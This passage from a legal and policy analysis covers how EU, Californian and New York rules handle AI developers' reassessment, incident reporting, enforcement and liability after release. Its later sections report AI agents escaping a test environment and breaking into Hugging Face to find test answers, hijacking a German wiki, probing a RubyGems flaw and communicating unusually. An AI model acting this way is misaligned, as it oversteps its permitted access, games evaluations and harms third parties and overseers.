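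Outside researchers can help only if they have access. Under the Code, a developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version, including the model's written reasoning if there is any. Evaluators must also get the version with the fewest safeguards, because a filter can hide an ability that attackers will later uncover. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on testing and disclosure, and it normally can't delay them from publishing their findings by more than 30 business days. Similarly safe models are exempt from this access requirement and from outside evaluation before release.

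These terms are strong as written, but the developer publishes the selection criteria and chooses the evaluators, and the Code does not quantify "adequate".

### What customers can send back

The recruitment company and the bank can see problems that the developer cannot. Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, the bank will have to tell the recruitment company if it has reason to think the ranking product endangers applicants' rights. The recruitment company will have to report serious incidents to a national authority. No provision expressly requires it to tell the model's developer, so the developer may never receive the information, even though it is the only company that can retrain the model.

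The Code goes a little further. It requires signatories with systemic-risk models to make serious incidents easier to report by telling downstream companies, users and others about any direct reporting channels. Customers still decide whether to use those channels.

When customers don't share their test results, the developer can miss problems that are only detectable in the combined data. Suppose 40 recruitment companies each test 50 pairs of applications. As explained earlier, 50 pairs are too few to distinguish a 1.5-point penalty from chance. If all 40 sent their results to the developer, it would have 2,000 pairs and a standard error of 8/√2000, or about 0.18, which is small enough to make the penalty obvious. The developer should still look at the companies separately, since a few products could have a penalty of four even if the average is 1.5.

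Privacy and commercial secrecy limit what customers can share. A CV identifies its owner, and a career break may reveal an illness or a pregnancy. The recruitment company's instructions may be its main commercial asset, and it has good reason to hide them from a developer that could launch a competing product. Some business contracts also forbid the developer from storing requests.

A developer can avoid most of this conflict when it wants to measure a known problem. It could send customers a set of invented applications to run through their finished products, and ask them to return only the differences in score. No applicant's data would leave the bank, and the recruitment company would not have to reveal its instructions. This works less well for problems nobody has thought of, because finding those usually requires someone to read real cases.

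Fear of liability is harder to deal with. If a company reports a three-point penalty, a rejected applicant's lawyer could try to use the report against it. Aviation offers a possible solution. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and others, removed the names, and published the lessons. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A neutral body could do something similar for companies that build on AI models, although applicants could still sue those companies even if regulators agreed not to penalise them.

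Monitoring is hardest when a developer releases a model's weights openly, because it cannot see how people use downloaded copies. It can still read public forums, test popular modified versions and ask users to report problems. If it discovers a dangerous ability this way, it can warn people and change its next model, but it cannot repair the downloaded copies or take them back. The developer therefore has to look further ahead when it assesses a model before an open release.

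### Deciding when to reassess

A developer can't repeat the whole assessment every time someone posts a strange output online, so it needs to decide in advance what would prompt a reassessment. The Code requires signatories to describe, in the risk report they send to the AI Office before release, the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risks would no longer hold. If one of those conditions later occurs, the developer has grounds to update the report.

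A developer could write similar conditions for ordinary uses, which the Code does not require. These examples are invented:

| Assumption in the original assessment | Condition that ends it | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Customers score about 200,000 applicants a month | More than 400,000 for two months in a row | Recalculate expected harm |
| The career-break penalty is below two points | Any customer reports three points or more on at least 500 pairs | Repeat the paired test with that customer's kind of instructions |
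| The model cannot complete a network attack unaided | New agent software doubles its score on a related public test | Repeat the attack tests with that software |
| The filter stops 99% of harmful requests | A published method gets more than 5% through | Test the method and change the filter |

Numbers like these stop a developer from deciding, once bad news arrives, that it is not bad enough to act on. The numbers will sometimes be wrong, and the developer should be able to change them, but it should record when and why.

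The Code's triggers for reassessment are broader. A signatory must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Examples include material changes in the model's abilities, the tools it can use or how people use it, and evidence that the original tests were inaccurate. Serious incidents and near misses also count, including those involving a similar model from another company. The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not.

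The deadline depends on who caused the change. If the developer deliberately changes the model in a way that requires a new assessment and report, it must finish both before releasing the change. If an outside development, such as new agent software, creates the need, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time". The difference makes sense because a developer can delay its own release but not other people's. However, a reasonable time could easily run to months while people are already using the new software.

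As a backstop, a signatory must send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It is exempt if a model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe. The first exemption leaves a gap because it can cover a model whose user base has grown tenfold. The developer would then have to update the report only if it noticed the growth and considered it material.

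Most of the triggers depend on what the developer knows or has reason to believe, so a company that monitors less will reassess less often. The Code's monitoring duty is supposed to prevent that, but it requires only "appropriate" monitoring. Signatories must also plan lighter tests at fixed dates or levels of use. These are probably the better protection, because they take place whether or not anyone has complained.

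### Retesting and changing the safeguards

Once a trigger is met, the developer should first repeat the tests that the change affects. The Code lets it reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. If new agent software has made the model better at breaking into networks, the developer needs new cyberattack tests with that software, but the earlier biology results may still be valid. If the software also lets the model order laboratory supplies, the biology results may no longer be valid.

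If one recruitment company reports a three-point career-break penalty, the developer can rerun its 1,000 pairs, first with its original instructions and then with instructions like the customer's. If only the second test shows the larger penalty, changing the instructions may fix it, and the developer should warn other customers with similar instructions. If both tests show it, something has changed on the developer's side, or the first assessment was wrong.

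The choice of safeguard depends partly on speed. A developer can change a filter or suspend an account the same day, whereas retraining takes longer and may alter behaviour that other customers rely on. If a systemic risk has become unacceptable, the Code also requires the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. Withdrawal disrupts customers when thousands of products depend on the model, so temporarily restricting one use or tool is often the better first step if the developer can enforce it.

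The signatory must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally. The Office may accept a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim version at once. Customers do not automatically receive the report. A signatory must publish a summary only if this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the recruitment company depends mainly on the documentation and change notices described in the last two sections.

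### Reporting serious incidents

Developers need to report some events sooner than they would a revised assessment. Article 55 of the Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines for these reports, counted from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. The deadlines also apply when the developer only thinks it reasonably likely that its model caused the harm.

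| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that criminals used its model to break into a hospital's computers. It must send an initial report by 6 March, covering the harm, the chain of events and its response so far. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, so the first is due by 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June and must include an analysis of the causes. The developer must keep its records for at least five years. A report does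 not count as an admission of wrongdoing.

The Act's definition of a serious incident is less clear than the table suggests. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of its terms are vague or undefined. The definition refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*, although Article 55 places the duty on developers of *models*. It also doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, which the Code adds as a separate category. A developer that has not signed the Code could argue that a breach counts only if it caused one of the harms in the definition, such as serious damage to property.

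Unfair ranking could count as a serious incident, because discrimination law protects a fundamental right. If a systemic-risk model's scoring led the bank to break that law, the model's developer would have 15 days to report the incident. But those 15 days start only when the developer learns that its model was involved, and the applicant, the bank and the recruitment company may all be unaware of the penalty. The developer of the 15-trillion-token model would have no duty under Article 55.

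### Who inside the developer is responsible

Reassessment can delay products and cost money, so it matters who decides whether to do it. Commitment 8 of the Code requires signatories to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk. The table shows one arrangement that the Code presumes sufficient.

| Responsibility | Who holds it | Work after release |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent body | Checks how management handles the risks |
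| Ownership | Executives in charge of research or products | Manage the risks and respond to incidents |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | Carries out and checks risk assessments |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar | Tells the board whether the process works |

In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret these rules. It focuses on how to allocate the four responsibilities, which the Commission considers the area most in need of clarification. The report combines legal analysis with practices from other safety-critical industries to produce priorities and a detailed checklist for developers.

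The most important feature is the separation of the second and third roles. The head of products has a strong incentive to believe that a new report from a customer is not material, while a risk officer who does not answer for sales can judge it more objectively. The risk officer also needs staff, money, computing power and access to information, which Commitment 8 requires the developer to provide in appropriate amounts. But Commitment 8 does not expressly give the risk officer power to stop a release or withdraw a model, so a developer could follow the suggested structure and still let the head of products win every disagreement.

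Smaller developers may use a simpler arrangement, in which one board member oversees the work and at least one manager supports and monitors it. Developers of any size benefit from naming the person who receives customers' reports and setting a deadline for deciding whether each one meets a trigger for reassessment. Otherwise a fairness complaint can sit in a technical support queue for weeks before anyone who understands the risk assessment reads it.

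### California and New York

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California followed that September with SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to match California's law more closely, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

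| | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a new risk report | Material changes in the model or its use, incidents, new evidence; also every six months for the most capable models | Releasing a new or substantially modified model | Releasing a new or substantially modified model |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
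| Who receives the incident report | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's financial regulator |
| Duty to tell downstream companies about an incident | None | None | None |

The American triggers are easier to apply because a company knows when it is releasing a model, but they mostly don't cover the reasons described above that an assessment goes out of date. For example, if other people's software makes an unchanged model much better at cyberattacks, neither state's law requires a new public report on that model. California partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to review their general safety framework every year.

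New York has the shorter standard reporting deadline, but the definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. California's definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A discriminatory ranking would not qualify under any category.

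None of these systems warns the recruitment company when another customer's incident reveals a fault in the model they share. California's incident reports are exempt from its public records law, which probably encourages developers to be candid but keeps the details from companies that might need them. A short notice to customers, leaving out anything an attacker could use, would be an easy improvement. It could state which versions were affected, which uses customers should check and what they should do in the meantime.

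### What release-based rules can miss

Rules that start to apply when a product is released are based on the assumption that a model does little harm before then. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. This kind of testing is supposed to make a release safe, but agents running on the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over six days, according to an independent investigation by the research institute METR, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

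Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such cases. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Most of a developer's duties depend on the model reaching the market. Andrš (2026) argues instead in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that some models a company never releases publicly may still fall under the Act. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

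GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement probably made this case easier, since it was already one of OpenAI's flagship models. If only the unreleased model had taken part, the argument for a legal duty to report would have been weaker, although the danger would have been about the same. The Code's signatories promise to manage risks and track incidents throughout a model's life, including development, but even under the Code, post-market monitoring begins only at release.

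California's SB 53 covers internal use more directly by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use of their own models. The intrusion still might not have counted as a reportable incident in California, because nobody was hurt.

Regulators knew of the incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Gao Ya's (2026) article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post. But an unsigned report, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had similar incidents, both informed the Commission before they went public.

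Earlier incidents had received less attention. In May, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German website and exchanged messages there. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in September that OpenAI had sent an incident report. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether it came in May or only after the story became public.

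A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI sent no formal report about another episode that month, which involved the software registry RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Independent security researchers revealed the episode in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. It also states that OpenAI did not report the German case, which contradicts Regnier's account.

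The events in May look like near misses, which the Code treats as possible grounds for reassessment but does not require developers to report on their own. According to Huxiu's commentary, staff noticed unusual communication between agents during testing in May and let training continue. If that is right, OpenAI had a useful warning two months before the intrusion. If developers had been required to send regulators a brief monthly list of near misses, someone outside the company might have learned of the warning, though a busy regulator could also have overlooked it.

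METR has since called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. It wants independent researchers to conduct or at least review these investigations, according to The Decoder. The AI Office has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information on security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the two companies had volunteered documents, which the Office found insufficient.

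## Checking compliance and seeking remedies

Suppose the developer's documentation states that the model shows no significant bias when it scores people. The recruitment company can confirm that this document exists by opening it, but somebody has to test the model to find out whether the statement is accurate. A person seeking compensation may have to prove something else, such as that a product was defective or that the developer could have foreseen the harm.

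| Route | Who can use it | What it can best prove | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office investigation | The AI Office | That documents exist, and whether they are accurate if it tests the model | Corrective measures, market restrictions, fines |
| Complaint under Article 89(2) | Companies that build on the model | That information is missing or wrong | An investigation, if the Commission decides to open one |
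| Contract claim | The developer's direct customers | That the developer broke a specific promise | Damages, often up to a cap |
| Product liability claim | Injured people | That a defective product caused the injury | Compensation |
| Discrimination claim | Rejected applicants | That the ranking disadvantaged a protected group | Compensation, mainly from the employer |

### What the AI Office can demand

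The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers. The Office can request documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. It can also require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

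Requesting documents mainly lets the Office confirm that they exist. To check whether they are accurate, it can evaluate the model. For example, it could run its own 1,000 pairs of job applications through the model and compare the result with the developer's statement about bias.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. The European Commission can ask for access to the model's source code, its weights and the computers that host it, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of the evaluation. This is sensible, because a developer that saw the test questions could prepare the model for them.

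The Commission may appoint outside experts, but it must take into account any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Christoph considers the pool of qualified evaluators small. This independence check could shrink it further, because many people who can test advanced models have worked for the companies that build them.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If the documentation only lacked a paragraph about career breaks, an order to correct it would be much more likely.

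Christoph estimates that the maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, would exceed €9 billion for a company like Alphabet. A developer can also be fined for refusing to answer a request or blocking an evaluation, so it cannot avoid penalties by withholding evidence. The recruitment company would not receive any money from these fines.

### How a case leads to a fine

The Commission must send a developer preliminary findings before fining it, and must allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole file, but must not share the confidential parts with the developer.

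In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. If there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, it can temporarily keep a model off the market on the basis of an apparent breach.

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period. If a developer corrects misleading documentation on 1 March 2027, the Commission has until 1 March 2032 to fine it. If the Commission requests information on 1 March 2030, the deadline moves to 1 March 2035. Later steps could extend it to 1 March 2037 at most, not counting time spent in court.

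A separate procedure will cover finished products that the AI Office supervises directly, including those whose provider also developed the underlying model. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that consultation on a draft ran until 9 November and that the Commission planned to adopt it by the end of the year. If the developer sold its own applicant-ranking product, the AI Office would supervise both the product and the model. A national authority remains responsible for the recruitment company's product, so that authority and the AI Office may both have to investigate the same career-break penalty.

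### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, had found the Office very cooperative before August, but it now expected developers to have their documentation ready. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

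In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described some of the questions. The Commission asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. These included developers that had not published the required summary of their training data.

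Virkkunen did not name the companies. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), cited a press report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among them.

Virkkunen's list of topics did not include whether integrators were getting the information developers owe them. The omission is understandable, since AI agents had broken into other companies' computers a few weeks earlier, but it suggests the duty to inform was not the Office's first concern.

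The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about those incidents. It asked how many there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still examining the answers and could open formal investigations that month.

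### Staffing and pace

McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* that the AI Office was getting 38 additional staff when enforcement began, roughly one for each company that received a request in August. In May, Christoph called the Office significantly under-resourced and cited a report by the non-profit Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

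Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has criticised the Commission for enforcing the Act too weakly, according to Uuk. Pour Demain and other groups argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

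In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talks are not sufficient. Talks can fix problems faster than a legal case, particularly when a developer has misunderstood a rule. But they are private, so customers cannot tell whether a developer has corrected a fault or only promised to.

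Four months is too short to judge the AI Office by its fines. The Commission opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, against X, in December 2023 and did not fine the company until two years later. A better early test would be whether the Office evaluates any models itself, because otherwise it must rely largely on developers' own accounts of their test results. If staff remain scarce, the Office will probably prioritize AI agents that attack other companies over a recruitment company's missing test results.

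### How the recruitment company can complain

Under Article 89(2), a company that builds an AI system on someone else's general-purpose model can complain to the Commission that the developer has broken its duties. The recruitment company can do this, but the applicant and the bank, which only uses the finished product, cannot. They also cannot use the AI Office's general complaint form, which excludes breaches of the developer's duties under Articles 53 to 55.

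Suppose the developer has signed the Code of Practice. On 1 March, the recruitment company asks whether the developer has tested for career-break penalties. By 1 April, the developer has not answered. Meanwhile, the company's own test shows a three-point penalty that the documentation does not mention.

The company fills in and signs a complaint form, then emails it to the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the company must identify itself, explain why it qualifies and give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. It should also give the developer's contact point, the facts, and the provisions it thinks the developer has broken. The form may be in any official EU language.

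Supporting evidence is encouraged, and what helps depends on the allegation.

| Allegation | Useful evidence | How hard it is to prove |
|---|---|---|
| A required item is missing | The documentation received, with its date and a list of the gaps | Easy, because the Commission can compare it with Annex XII |
| The developer ignored a question | The question, proof of delivery and the reason the company needs the answer | Fairly easy, although the 14-day limit comes from a voluntary code |
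| The documentation is out of date | Saved responses from before and after an update, with model names and dates | Harder, because the company must show that the model itself changed |
| The documentation omits an important limitation | Results from paired applications, the instructions used and sales material promoting recruitment | Hardest, because the developer may reply that it did not know or that the company's instructions caused the penalty |

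The company should repeat its test with the developer's recommended settings and several sets of instructions. If the penalty appears every time, the developer will find it harder to blame the company's product. Invented applications are best because they don't expose real applicants' CVs.

It should also check the model's release date, because a complaint about a model released before 2 August 2025 may be premature until August 2027.

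A company that complains to the Commission gets a reference number and a promise that the Commission will examine the information and treat it confidentially. The Commission will also say if the complaint is ineligible or outside its remit. It does not promise to reply by a set date, open an investigation, obtain the missing information or arrange compensation. If it opens formal proceedings because of the complaint and later wants to close them without a decision against the developer, it must first hear the company's views. The company has no such right under the procedural rules if the Commission never opens proceedings.

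PPC Land, a trade news site, points out that complaints are not anonymous, that the Commission keeps the personal data in them for ten years after closing the file, and that the accused developer can see the file to defend itself. Under the procedural rules, the developer gets this access only after the preliminary findings. The complaining company can ask the Commission to protect its business secrets, such as the instructions in its product, but it will probably have to supply a version with the secrets removed.

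A small company that depends on one developer may decide not to complain about it. In Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk and Andrš ask for stronger protection for third parties that give the Commission information. Their comments concern the separate procedure for AI systems, but an integrator complaining about its supplier has at least as much to fear. The Commission has an anonymous whistleblower tool for eligible individuals with a professional connection to a provider or deployer.

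Outsiders are unlikely to learn how well the channel works unless complainants publish their own cases. The Commission could publish yearly figures on how many complaints it received, how long it took to assess them and how many led to corrections, without naming companies.

### Contract terms and liability caps

A contract with a promise specific enough to test can give the recruitment company a quicker remedy. For example, the developer might promise that the average career-break penalty will stay below one point on an agreed set of 1,000 pairs. If a new version's average penalty is 2.4 points, the company can prove the breach without showing what the developer knew. A promise to "use reasonable efforts to reduce bias" would be much harder to enforce.

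Most suppliers cap their liability, commonly at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, as OpenAI did in its 2023 business terms. Such contracts usually also exclude indirect losses and disclaim any guarantee that the model's outputs are accurate.

Suppose the recruitment company pays the developer €60,000 a year. After release, the company discovers the penalty, spends €50,000 on new tests, refunds €300,000 to its customers and pays €150,000 to settle claims. Its losses are €500,000, but the cap limits its recovery to €60,000, or 12%. If the company promised the bank a higher limit than it got from the developer, it has to cover the difference itself.

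A company with some bargaining power should therefore negotiate the exceptions to the cap as well as the amount. It could ask for a higher limit if the developer supplies false documentation or changes a fixed version without notice. It could also ask for the right to end the contract and recover prepaid fees. Many European countries do not let a company limit its liability for deliberate harm, and some restrict limits for gross negligence, but the recruitment company would have to prove that the developer acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

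Developers have a reasonable argument for capping their liability. One flaw could affect 18,000 business customers at once, and unlimited liability to all of them could bankrupt the developer or force it to raise prices sharply. But a cap tied to fees is a poor measure of potential harm, because sending 400 applications through a model costs very little compared with what the applicants could lose.

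### The new EU rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states had until that date to write it into national law. Older products stay under the previous rules, from 1985. If a model changes every few weeks, parties will probably dispute which rules apply to it.

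An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Whether a product is defective depends on the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a warning alone does not make an unsafe product safe. The assessment takes into account the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which can include misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances.

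The manufacturer of a defective component can also be liable if the component made the finished product defective. Suppose a company builds a symptom-checking app on the developer's model, and the app tells a user with chest pain to go back to bed. If the user suffers a heart attack that prompt treatment would have prevented, they could sue both companies. The developer's terms might forbid medical advice, but if the developer supplied the model knowing what the app was for, it would struggle to argue that this use was unforeseeable.

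The developer could defend itself by showing that the fault lay in the app's design rather than in the model. It could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The test is objective, so a developer that never looked for a discoverable defect cannot rely on its ignorance. This gives developers a stronger incentive to look for defects than a duty to disclose only "known" limitations would.

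The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove a defect. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant documents, and it must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. A breach of the AI Act's safety requirements could trigger this presumption, but failing to give integrators a required document might not.

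If both companies are liable, the user can recover the full amount from either. The companies cannot use a contract to reduce what they owe the user, but a contract between them can affect how they split that amount. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, so a company that uses such a model in a commercial app may have to pay the full amount itself.

The directive offers little help to the rejected job applicant. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. According to its recitals, discrimination or purely financial loss is not enough on its own to establish liability. The recruitment company cannot claim for its lost business either, because the directive compensates only natural persons.

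### What the job applicant can claim

A rejected applicant can more easily sue the bank under discrimination law. Women take more career breaks than men, so penalizing career breaks could be indirect sex discrimination unless the bank can justify it. Under EU law, if an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that it didn't discriminate.

Those facts are hard to find because the applicant has only a rejection letter. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired. But it added that a court may count an employer's refusal to disclose anything as one sign of discrimination.

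The applicant may be able to learn more through data protection law. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. The recruitment company's ranking may count as such a decision, since the bank's recruiter reads only the top 20 applications. The applicant could then ask how the system produced the score, but the recruitment company can explain only what it knows about the model.

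Bringing a claim against the developer is difficult by either route. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused the harm, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, have since called for new liability rules, in part because of the incidents in 2026.

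American job applicants have had some success in suing the maker of hiring software. Derek Mobley, who says that employers using Workday's screening tools rejected more than 100 of his applications, sued Workday in 2023. Workday denies that its tools discriminate and argues that its customers make the hiring decisions. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. Mobley's theory applies more readily to a company that screens applicants than to one that only supplies the underlying model.

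### Suing the supplier of a model in the United States

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested whether a company that supplies AI technology can be liable for another company's product. Megan Garcia sued in Florida in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself following months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She also sued Google, where Character Technologies' founders had worked on language models. She alleged that Google had contributed technology, staff and money, and was liable as a component manufacturer.

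Google replied that it was a separate company and had not designed or managed the app or any of its components. Character Technologies argued that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the US Constitution. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue, including the component claim against Google. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and was not prepared to hold at that stage that its output was speech.

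The court ruled only that Garcia's allegations, if true, could support a claim. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury weighed the evidence against Google and no higher court reviewed the theory.

American law usually requires a claimant suing a component's supplier to show that the component was itself defective, or that the supplier substantially participated in building it into the finished product and that this made the product defective. Showing that the supplier could foresee a dangerous use is generally not enough. A developer that only sells access to a general-purpose model could argue that it is no more liable than a steelmaker whose customer builds an unsafe ladder.

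This rule could discourage the cooperation that integrators need. If the developer's engineers help the recruitment company write instructions and choose a scoring scale, they may make the product fairer, but they also make it easier to argue that the developer took part in its design. Courts could reduce the problem by distinguishing between giving a customer accurate safety information and helping the customer design the product.

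California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The *Los Angeles Times* reports that the state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Evidence that staff had noticed unusual communication between agents two months earlier could help the state. OpenAI could respond that staff could notice such messages without expecting an attack on another company, and that it was running the tests to find dangerous abilities. The case is only three weeks old. It concerns OpenAI's own testing rather than a customer's product, so even a victory for the state would help the recruitment company only indirectly.

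In claims like these, a developer's own risk assessment could be the claimant's best evidence if it is dated, names a use, estimates the harm and records a decision to release anyway. A developer that keeps no such record can still be liable, because courts often ask what a reasonable company would have foreseen. The developer is in a stronger position if its records also show that it tested the use, warned its customers and acted on what they reported.
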